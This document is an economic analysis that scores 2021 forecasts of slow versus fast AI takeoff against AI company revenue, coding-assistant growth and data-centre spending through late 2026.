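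These percentages give a very rough idea of how much of the $204 billion depended on learned prediction. If removing it had reduced sales by 5%, as in the Alibaba experiment, the figure would be about $10 billion a year. If advertisers had cut their spending by 24%, the share of customers they lost in the Meta experiment, it would be about $49 billion. The true figure could be higher, because neither experiment removed every model, or lower, because advertisers would have had fewer good places to move their money if all platforms had lost their models at once.

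Even the larger figure, about 0.06% of world output in 2019, was too small to show up in GDP. A business that took ten years to reach that size would have added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to growth each year. Much of it would have been missing from GDP anyway. Firms buy advertising to sell other things, so an ad that moves a customer from one shoe shop to another adds nothing to the shops' combined sales. Any benefit to the users of free services is consumer surplus, which GDP leaves out.

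### Larger models in the same business

The technology behind ad ranking has become more like that behind chatbots. In 2025 Meta described GEM, an ad-recommendation model that it said was trained at the scale of a large language model. Smaller models learn from GEM's predictions and then choose the ads that people see. Meta reported that GEM had increased conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants, by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's main feed. The same year, Google told advertisers that its AI Max tools, which find relevant searches beyond an advertiser's chosen keywords and adapt the ad's text, typically brought 14% more conversions at a similar cost per conversion.

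Both are averages from companies that want to sell more ads, and more conversions don't automatically mean more revenue for the platform. In the example above, better prediction raised the site's revenue when shops competed for the same visitors and lowered it when they didn't. Meta expects to share the gain with advertisers. The AdExchanger trade-press article *Meta Is Opening Up A Smidge More To Third-Party Attribution* reports that Meta warned advertisers to expect higher prices per thousand views as its system gets better at finding valuable conversions. A Meta representative said that the cost of each sale would fall at the same time.

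### Whether ad ranking belongs in the count

In 2023, Christiano used a narrower category, measuring progress by the revenue of "general and giant deep learning systems" in *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong. He guessed that these systems would earn about $1 billion that year. Google and Facebook together sold that much advertising every two days in 2019, so he must have excluded most ad ranking.

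He wasn't sure exactly where to draw the line, but he had in mind systems that benefit so strongly from scale that doubling the computing power more than doubles the economic value. Ad ranking doesn't seem to work that way. With two shops of each kind in the example, going from 60% correct guesses to perfect knowledge raises revenue from $22 to $30. More computing power can't raise it further, because the visitors don't want any more shoes. A general system that runs out of gains in one kind of work can move on to another.

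What counts as AI revenue makes a large difference to how strongly the evidence seems to favour slow takeoff. Christiano supposed that someone with the fast takeoff view might expect AI's impact before takeoff to end up anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion rules out the lowest two steps, which leaves the fast view with two-thirds of its probability and favours slow takeoff by 3 to 2. If the $204 billion of advertising counts, revenue had passed more than four steps by 2019, and the evidence would already have favoured slow takeoff by about 3.5 to 1.

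That second number is hard to take seriously. Everyone in the 2021 argument knew how much Google earned, and nobody treated it as evidence about takeoff. A commenter made a similar objection even to the $1 billion. He pointed out that translation was supposedly a $60 billion industry and that tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. He argued that it had therefore been obvious for decades that AI well short of AGI could earn at least $1 billion, so reaching that figure shouldn't change anyone's mind. Christiano replied that he hadn't found it obvious that a model trained to imitate people would be able to handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He cared about the revenue because it was a sign of how general the systems had become. Ad revenue is very little evidence of generality, since a model that predicts clicks can't do any of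 those jobs.

There is still a reasonable gradualist case for counting some of this business. Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI would make most of its profits in areas that already earned nearly as much, and advertising is the clearest example of a business where better models add a few percent at a time. Advertising profits also paid for research that led to later systems. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. So a large, profitable industry existed in time to fund more general systems, as the gradualist account of investment requires. But the money came from selling ads, and the ad models weren't weaker versions of AGI in the sense of Christiano's first premise.

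The same history fits Yudkowsky's view at least as well. He expected AI to make money in lightly regulated markets while GDP grew much as before, and online advertising was such a market for most of its growth. Companies don't need a licence to improve an ad ranking model, and one of the sharpest restrictions on the business came from Apple rather than a government. By 2019 the industry had grown for a decade without any visible change in the trend of world output.

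Ad ranking before 2020 is therefore better left out of the main count. It was already known when both sides made their forecasts, and it is consistent with both views. The gains from models like GEM are harder to exclude, because they come from training at a scale close to that of the systems Christiano wanted to count. In the same thread, he suggested that cost might be a better measure than revenue, partly because revenue depends on whether a transaction happens inside one firm or between two. Meta builds GEM and uses it in its own auctions, so there is no sale of AI. If a 3% to 5% gain in conversions passed fully into Meta's prices, it would be worth $3 billion to $5 billion a year for every $100 billion of ads, and none of that would appear in the revenue of companies that sell access to AI models.

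## How fast has AI company revenue grown, and how does it compare with the forecasts?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sell access to the kind of general systems that Christiano wanted to count. Their combined revenue grew more than fourfold, from about $4.1 billion in 2024 to about $17.6 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 add up to about $87 billion, which would be about a fivefold increase. The 2026 total would be 0.07% of world output, about a third of the share that Google's and Facebook's advertising had in 2019.

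Anthropic's part of those totals, $386 million and then $4.6 billion, comes from accounts it filed with the US market regulator, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026). OpenAI's part is less certain. It took in $3.7 billion in 2024, and in late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed "well more" than $13 billion for that year, according to The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI* (2025). Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), an opinionated market commentary that relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI expects roughly $35 billion for 2026. The $52 billion for Anthropic is a projection by Goldman Sachs, which leads the sale of Anthropic's shares and so has an interest in a high number, as Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4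 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026) notes.

### Run rates since 2023

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on run rates. Anthropic announced some of its own, such as the figure of over $5 billion in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Valued at $183 Billion Amid ‘Exponential Growth in Demand’*. Anonymous sources supplied others, including the early 2025 figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI?* (2025) and the $12 billion for OpenAI that Mukherjee (2025) took from The Information in *OpenAI revenue doubles to $12 bn*. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the company's figure for the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CFO says annualised revenue crosses US$20 billion in 2025* (2026).

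Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October 2026, provided firmer numbers. A company must file this kind of prospectus in the United States before it sells shares to the public, and auditors check the yearly accounts in it but not the quarterly ones. OpenAI has filed only confidentially and plans to list in 2027.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
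| End of 2023 | over $2 billion | | A journalist, Clara Collier |
| December 2024 | $5.5 billion | nearly $1 billion | OpenAI; unnamed sources for Anthropic |
| March 2025 | | $2 billion | Unnamed sources |
| May 2025 | | $3 billion | Unnamed sources |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | $12 billion | | Unnamed source |
| August 2025 | | over $5 billion | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | | nearly $7 billion | Anthropic |
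| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | | OpenAI's chief financial officer |
| May 2026 | | $47 billion | Press report |
| End of July 2026 | | $65 billion | Press reports |
| July–September 2026 | | $68 billion | Anthropic's filing (the quarter's revenue times four) |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | | OpenAI's documents for investors; its chief financial officer |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | | Unnamed sources |

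The two companies' combined run rate was about $7 billion at the end of 2024. A year later it had quadrupled to $29 billion, if Anthropic met its internal goal of $9 billion. By September 2026 it had quadrupled again to about $118 billion, which is 0.09% of world output.

Revenue growth at both companies has slowed since the summer. Anthropic's revenue was about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, then $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. It grew by a factor of 2.3, then 2.4, then 1.5. The last two revenue figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and the earlier ones are derived by subtraction. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion at the end of July, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), is close to the average for the whole quarter, so growth in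 August and September was probably modest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown to models that compared poorly with rivals' at the time, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

OpenAI's sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September 2026, but its run rate then stayed at $50 billion for two months. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* links the stall to the weak reception of the next model. OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker. Those figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Customers evidently switch easily, so the two companies' combined growth is a better guide to demand for AI than the growth of either one.

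### Run rate against booked revenue

A growing company's run rate is higher than its booked revenue for the past year. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of *g* over a year, the run rate at the end of that year is *g* × ln(*g*) / (*g* − 1) times the booked revenue. That is 1.6 times for threefold growth and 2.6 times for tenfold growth. OpenAI ended 2025 with a run rate of over $20 billion but booked about $13 billion. Its booked revenue is consistent with its run rate. It booked $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, or $8.6 billion at an annual rate, which is between its run rates of $5.5 billion at the start of that period and $10 billion at the end.

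A run rate can also overstate the coming year's revenue if customers start spending less. Subscribers usually keep paying for a while, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of text its models read and write. They brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). These customers can halve their spending the next month without cancelling anything. So far they have mostly spent more, and by September 2026 customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

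### Sales through cloud companies

Many businesses buy Claude through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales came to $2.16 billion in 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue, and Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic reported the full dollar as revenue and the 16 cents as an expense, which accountants call gross reporting. Under net reporting, it would report only about 84 cents as revenue.

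Fees now make a much larger difference. Cloud sales were 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, and its fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). That increase would equal about 35% of cloud sales if the cloud companies received all of it, but the sales partners include other companies. Subtracting the increase from Anthropic's revenue for the half-year lowers that revenue by 17%.

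OpenAI leaves sales through outside cloud companies out of its run rate, which led to a $20 billion error in reports of its revenue in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that documents OpenAI had given investors put it at about $50 billion. According to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, investors had added cloud sales to OpenAI's August figure to compare it with Anthropic's, bringing OpenAI's total to $40 billion. When OpenAI told them that revenue had since grown 70%, they applied that rate to the $40 billion. If the growth rate referred to OpenAI's own measure, that measure stood at about $29 billion in August.

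Whether OpenAI trails Anthropic, as Business Today concluded, depends on how revenue is counted. Anthropic leads by $68 billion to $50 billion when each company uses its own method. Without cloud sales, Anthropic's figure falls to about $35 billion, assuming those sales kept their 48% share in the third quarter, and OpenAI is well ahead. If both figures include cloud sales, the two companies are about level, assuming the investors' $70 billion is a fair guess at OpenAI's total.

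### Counting the same dollar several times

Suppose a software company sells a coding assistant for $120 and buys $100 worth of Claude through Amazon to run it. Amazon keeps a $16 fee. Anthropic spends about $55 of its $100 on computing, the same proportion as in the first half of 2026, and rents much of that computing from Amazon and other cloud companies. The software company reports $120 in revenue, Anthropic reports $100, and the cloud companies report up to $71. Together they report up to $291, although the only final customer paid $120.

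To avoid this, a total can include the developers' revenue but not the computing they buy. Including both companies' cloud sales, this comes to about $140 billion a year at September's pace, or 0.11% of world output. This underestimates what customers spend because it omits Google's, Meta's and the Chinese companies' own models, as well as anything software firms add to the price. However, some of the total comes from AI companies buying from each other. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including other developers training their models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

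Anthropic's prospectus also cites a much larger number, an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031. Anthropic thinks this is probably too low. But the estimate measures economic impact, not revenue, and because it covers several years, it isn't comparable with a single year of world output.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and spent about $8.9 billion of it on computing and at least $2.7 billion on partners' fees. If it rented all the computing, its value added was at most $4.6 billion. The rest of the revenue counts towards GDP as the value added of cloud companies, chipmakers and electricity suppliers.

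### Losses and computing costs

Anthropic's accounts include an operating loss and a net loss. The operating loss is how much more it spent on running the business than it earned. The net loss also includes changes in the value of its convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Charge for convertible notes and similar instruments | Net loss |
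|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $34.3 billion | $42.0 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $94.3 billion | $104 billion |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Anthropic recorded a $94.3 billion charge because its valuation rose. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may take shares now worth $100 instead of repayment. If the share price triples, the investor's claim is worth $300, and accounting rules require the company to record a $200 loss even though it has paid out no money. According to thezvi, Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still has about $131 billion.

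Operating profit or loss is therefore the better guide to whether customers pay enough to cover costs, and by that measure Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its computing costs fell from about $2 for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 cents a year later.

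The improvement may have stopped. Anthropic's computing costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. About $9.8 billion of that came in the third quarter, which was more than in the whole first half and equal to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so Anthropic's revenue has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered.

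OpenAI's costs are harder to establish because it doesn't publish its accounts. In mid-2025 it expected to use up about $8 billion in cash that year. The Daily Upside cites reports that running its models may have cost as much as $5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than its $4.3 billion in revenue. The Wall Street Journal puts OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion through the end of the decade.

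### Christiano's and Kokotajlo's forecasts

Christiano's guess of $1 billion in revenue for 2023 was about right, though he had allowed that it could be much too low if there was a lot he didn't know about. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $2 billion at the end of the year. If it had climbed steadily from close to zero, OpenAI would have taken in about $1 billion during the year, and Anthropic's $41 million barely changes the total.

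He also thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion over the next two to three years, if not faster, which means growing by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 a year from a base of $1 billion. The two companies booked $17.6 billion in 2025 and will probably book about $87 billion in 2026, which would mean average growth of about 4.4-fold a year. Revenue was therefore 1.8 times the $10 billion forecast after two years and will probably be almost 9 times after three, though he did allow for faster growth.

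His third figure was for the technology of 2023, which he thought could easily earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress or any change in regulation. Nobody can test this directly, because the companies kept releasing better models. At the end of 2024, even with models better than those of early 2023, the combined run rate was only about $7 billion. But businesses need time to adopt a new tool, so the old models might still have reached $10 billion eventually. In his description of slow takeoff, revenue reaches the tens of trillions of dollars, at least 85 times the current run rate, before growth becomes explosive.

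In August 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI development in which AI revenue in 2023 is high enough to recoup training costs of more than $100 million. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, judged that this had happened and noted that few people expected it in 2021. Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with superhuman AI, thought the whole 2021 story had turned out closer to reality than he had expected.

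OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was probably around ten times the $100 million minimum, so the forecast was right for OpenAI if it meant the cost of training one model. It was wrong for Anthropic, whose operating loss was thirteen times its revenue that year. The story was also vague about amounts, which makes it easier to get right. Kokotajlo did get the business side wrong when he expected AI assistants to play video games with their users by 2026. He now says he should have calculated how expensive that would be and how little revenue it would bring.

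### The companies' own forecasts

Anthropic underestimated its own growth by more than Christiano underestimated the industry's in the first two years of his forecast. In October 2025 it was aiming for a revenue run rate of $20 billion by the end of 2026, or $26 billion in the best case, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). By May 2026 its run rate was $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

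OpenAI first underestimated its growth and then overestimated it. In internal documents from 2024, the company targeted $100 billion in revenue for 2029. A year later Altman talked about reaching that in 2027, and the company now expects $105 billion that year. To book that much, its run rate in 2027 must average more than twice what it was in November 2026. The November run rate was already almost 20% below OpenAI's internal target for the fourth quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion.

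| Forecast | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023: about $1 billion of revenue in 2023 | Probably about $1 billion | About right |
| Christiano, 2023: $10 billion within two to three years | $17.6 billion in 2025, about $87 billion projected for 2026 | Too low by a factor of 1.8 to 9 |
| Christiano, 2023: $10–100 billion a year from existing technology | Better models replaced that technology | Not testable |
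| Kokotajlo, 2021: 2023 revenue recoups training costs of over $100 million | Probably true of OpenAI, false of Anthropic | Right for the leading company |
| Anthropic, October 2025: run rate of $20–26 billion at the end of 2026 | $68 billion in the third quarter | Too low by a factor of 2.6 to 3.4 |
| OpenAI, 2024: $100 billion in 2029 | Run rate of $50 billion in late 2026 | Probably too low |
| OpenAI, 2026: run rate of about $62 billion in the fourth quarter | $50 billion in November | Too high by a factor of 1.2 |

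Anthropic's growth is harder to reconcile with Christiano's 2021 prediction that AI would make its profits in areas already earning almost as much. If Goldman's projection is right, Anthropic's revenue will be more than 130 times as high in 2026 as in 2024, with much of it coming from tools that write software. The prediction hasn't strictly failed, because it was about profits and Anthropic has hardly made any yet. Anthropic's growth also isn't the sudden wealth that Christiano's view rules out, since the company sold weaker models at every stage and lost $11.6 billion on its operations from 2023 to 2025. But he expected revenue to grow nearer twofold than tenfold a year for the AI businesses he put numbers on, and Anthropic is about to complete a third year of roughly tenfold growth.

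## Did coding assistants grow the way either side expected?

Much of Anthropic's growth comes from coding assistants, the one product that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed by name and at length in 2021. In February 2026, Anthropic's own coding tool was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Christiano's rough forecast implied at most $320 million for 2026. Yudkowsky had said that neither a big leap in this market nor five years of stagnation would surprise him.

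### The bet they never settled

Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public code, could turn an English description into a short program. OpenAI demonstrated it in August 2021, a month before Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about it. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a high level. He doubted that the best earlier assistant on the market could have written an asteroid game, even in an equally rigged demonstration. Christiano agreed that Codex made for a radically better demonstration but thought neither tool was useful yet.

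Christiano expected models to improve smoothly with each doubling of size or each year of research. In his view, the public would see a jump only if nobody built a product until the technology was already good enough to matter a great deal. If the first version was nearly useless, its value would climb gradually from almost nothing. He thought Codex had come early, so he expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would eventually speed up programming very significantly.

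He guessed that the value of Codex would start below $10 million a year and double yearly, which would make it less than $320 million in 2026, after five doublings. He also expected its value to stay modest compared with the cost of the research.

Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else". Christiano wanted to set a line, with one of them betting over and the other under, because he doubted that a commercial failure would surprise him more than it would Yudkowsky. Big jumps in value would surprise him. Yudkowsky then suggested that, unless Codex stagnated, Christiano could win if its income followed a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky could win if it looked "jumpier". Yudkowsky asked how they could measure that, but they never agreed on an answer.

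### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub Copilot was the first coding assistant to attract a large number of paying customers. It appeared in June 2021 as a free preview that ran on Codex and suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, began charging $10 a month for it a year later. Microsoft reported more than 400,000 subscribers after the first month and more than a million paying users in October 2023. In July 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Copilot was a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. GitHub's annual revenue at the time of the purchase was reportedly $200 million to $300 million.

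The start-up Anysphere built Cursor, a code editor designed around language models. Its annualized revenue passed $100 million around January 2025, $500 million by June and $1 billion by November.

Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. Claude Code is an agent, so it carries out whole tasks instead of suggesting lines of code. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, a developer might ask it to fix a bug, and it then reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and produces changes for the developer to review. An agent reads and writes far more text than an autocomplete tool, so its maker has more to charge for. Claude Code passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025, according to the investment firm Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic put the figure at over $2.5 billion on 12 February 2026,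 in an announcement that the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

OpenAI stopped offering the original Codex models to most developers in March 2023. In 2025 it reused the name for an agent that competes with Claude Code. It sells the new Codex largely through ChatGPT subscriptions, so Codex revenue is hard to separate from other subscription revenue. In February 2026 OpenAI said that more than a million developers had used the new Codex in the previous month.

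The table compares Christiano's upper limit with rough totals for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

| Year | Christiano's upper limit | Approximate run rate late in the year | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10 million | Almost nothing | |
| 2022 | $20 million | $50 million | |
| 2023 | $40 million | $120 million | 2.4 times |
| 2024 | $80 million | $350 million | 3 times |
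| 2025 | $160 million | $2.4 billion | 7 times |
| 2026 | $320 million | $7–14 billion for Claude Code alone | 6–12 times for Claude Code alone |

The Copilot figures for 2022 and 2023 are the number of subscribers times $120 a year. The 2022 figure is probably too high because many subscribers were on free trials that summer, and the 2023 figure is too low because business customers paid more. The 2024 figure adds about $100 million for Cursor to $250 million for Copilot. The 2025 figure assumes that Copilot's revenue didn't fall, so it probably understates the total.

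The 2026 range is an extrapolation from Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue. In February, Anthropic's total run rate was $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), so Claude Code made up about 18% of it. By the end of October, the total was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Claude Code's run rate would then be about $14 billion if it had kept its share, or about $7 billion if its share had halved.

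### How far off the doubling forecast was

Christiano's curve wouldn't reach $2.5 billion until 2029. Revenue had to grow about 3.5-fold a year to get from $10 million in September 2021 to $2.5 billion in February 2026. The three products together earned about three times his limit in 2023 and about fifteen times in 2025.

On a strict reading, his forecast was about Codex, which OpenAI withdrew after less than two years, so the forecast can't be scored against later products. But he and Yudkowsky were using Codex as an example of how a technology's value develops, and Yudkowsky's version of the bet was about "Codex tech". On that reading, the totals above are too low because they leave out other companies' coding tools and developers' direct spending on models. Claude handles 42% to 54% of companies' AI coding work and OpenAI's models handle about 21%, according to survey data cited by Inter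 Capital. Cursor and Copilot also run partly on Claude, and what they pay Anthropic isn't part of Claude Code's revenue.

Christiano's other forecast, that the value would be modest compared with the cost of research, held up better. Anthropic spent about $17 billion from 2023 to 2025, counting its revenue plus its operating losses. Claude Code's revenue run rate in February 2026 was about 15% of that. Christiano had said that he would be surprised if research spending produced something worth much more than it cost, though even a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case picked for its success. By that measure, Claude Code's revenue was not surprising. He seems to have underestimated how quickly companies would put money into coding models, even though he predicted rapidly increasing investment in AI in the same conversation.

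### Was the growth smooth?

In smooth exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year. The yearly factors in the table rise from 2.4 to 3 to 7, so growth was accelerating, but annual figures are too coarse to show much else. A product that grows 19% every month ends the year eight times as large, and so does one that doubles in three separate months and doesn't grow in the other nine. Yudkowsky would have had a good case for calling the second product's growth jumpy.

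Claude Code looks more like the second product. Inter Capital says that its revenue more than doubled in roughly three months, but most of that growth came in the last six weeks. Anthropic said in February that revenue had more than doubled since the beginning of 2026, so it can't have been much above $1.25 billion at New Year. That is roughly a quarter more, at most, than the $1 billion it passed in November. The number of weekly users also doubled in those six weeks, so most of the growth came from more people using it, with little change in what each of them spent. Business subscriptions quadrupled over the same period, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*.

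The most likely cause is better models. In his talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison called November 2025 an inflection point, especially for coding. The blogger sahilds1 (2026), summarizing the talk in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison*, wrote that coding agents had become good enough to do real work. Willison added that this took a little while to become clear, which would explain why the revenue came in January.

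The models had improved partly through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Willison (2025), in his review of the year, *2025*, traces this method to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 and says that nearly every other major lab adopted it. Code suits the method well because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. The company said in February that use of Codex had doubled since mid-December, when it released a new coding model. Two competing products doubled at about the same time, so customers switching between them can't explain the growth. New annual budgets might explain part of it.

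Anthropic's total revenue, much of which comes from coding, also grew in bursts. Its run rate reached $19 billion in March 2026 and $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. From the end of 2025 to May, it grew by more than 40% a month on average. Growth then slowed to about 14% a month until the end of July and 8% a month from August to October. thezvi partly blames weaker models, including Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, for this slowdown, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

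A jump in what coding tools can do may or may not show up in revenue. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, and the model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to the company's prospectus, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. A customer who switches has to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue from them. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry in 2021 that a company's earnings from coding tools might not change much as the tools improved.

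Monthly income was jumpier than a smooth exponential, and growth sped up soon after models improved. But the jumps were doublings, and they are becoming frequent. In November 2026 Willison published a post called *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. Without monthly data, a series that doubles three times a year is hard to tell from one that grows steadily eightfold a year.

### What each man got right

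Coding assistants succeeded in the order Christiano's argument predicts, with weak tools first and slightly better ones after them. Copilot was earning over $100 million a year before Cursor became a large business, and Cursor was earning hundreds of millions before Claude Code was. Claude Code then went from public release to $1 billion a year in about six months. On its own, that looks like the sudden success Christiano thought unlikely, but its customers had already been buying weaker tools for three years. He did underestimate the speed of growth, and he had said that an error in that direction would surprise him.

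Yudkowsky was right to name coding as a field where income might jump. Nobody needs a licence to sell a program that edits code, and developers can try one right away. He was less exact about the timing. He had said he wouldn't be surprised by a leap within two years that ended with lots of programmers using the technology. By October 2023 Copilot had a little over a million paying users, and the steepest growth came more than two years later. He also gave no figure for the size of a leap, and he earns only a little credit for the one that happened because stagnation wouldn't have surprised him either.

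Neither man's forecast covered the coding that AI companies do for themselves, which doesn't appear in the revenue of any coding product. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the company's amended prospectus, that its staff's use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. In April it passed Anthropic's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. The dollar value is probably inflated, because staff don't pay those prices and may use Claude for work that no customer would pay for. But Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

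## Does the spending on AI data centres count as economic impact?

In September 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers were paying about $140 billion a year for AI. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which own much of the world's AI computing power, were spending about five times as much on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. Their forecasts for 2026 total $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January, their combined forecast was about $640 billion.

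| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | 0.9% |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 1.3% |
| 2026 (forecast in October) | $720–740 billion | 2.2–2.3% |

The 2024 figure follows from Fitzgerald's calculation that the four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. The 2025 figure is a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware cites in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026).

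Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery equipment, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the gross value of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* by Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026). But the totals omit data centres that the companies rent. Meta is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of new data centres in Louisiana and Texas and will lease them once they open. Other companies are building too, including SpaceX, which plans to invest $88 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

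US telecoms companies' capital spending peaked in 2000 at a little over 1% of GDP, about half the share that the four technology companies will reach in 2026. British railway construction was far larger, at around 7% of GDP in 1847 by economic historians' estimates, and Britain's output then grew by roughly 2% a year for decades. So countries have invested on this scale before without anything resembling a takeoff. The railway comparison slightly overstates the AI boom, because the four companies build all over the world, while British railway companies built at home.

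### How a $100 server enters GDP

GDP is the sum of household consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. The first three include spending on foreign goods, so statisticians subtract imports to remove it.

A $100 server that Amazon imports therefore leaves US GDP unchanged, like the imported chips in the accounting firm example. The subtraction only cancels the entry under investment, so it doesn't mean the import harmed the economy. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concludes that AI investment is holding growth back. But much of the same equipment is also added to GDP as investment.

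A data centre also needs a building, and local contractors usually put it up. Alphabet said 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. If it imported all the equipment and bought everything else from American suppliers, each $100 it spent in the United States would add $35 to US GDP. The true figure depends on how many of the servers are made in the United States and how many of the building's parts are imported.

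Timing can also distort the estimates. If a wholesaler imports the server in September and Amazon installs it in November, inventories rise by $100 in the third quarter and fall by $100 in the fourth, when equipment investment rises by $100. GDP is unchanged in both quarters, but an economist who compares only equipment investment with imports would find that AI reduced growth in the third quarter and raised it in the fourth. Inventories accounted for most of the pickup in US growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to the economist James Hamilton's Econbrowser post *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

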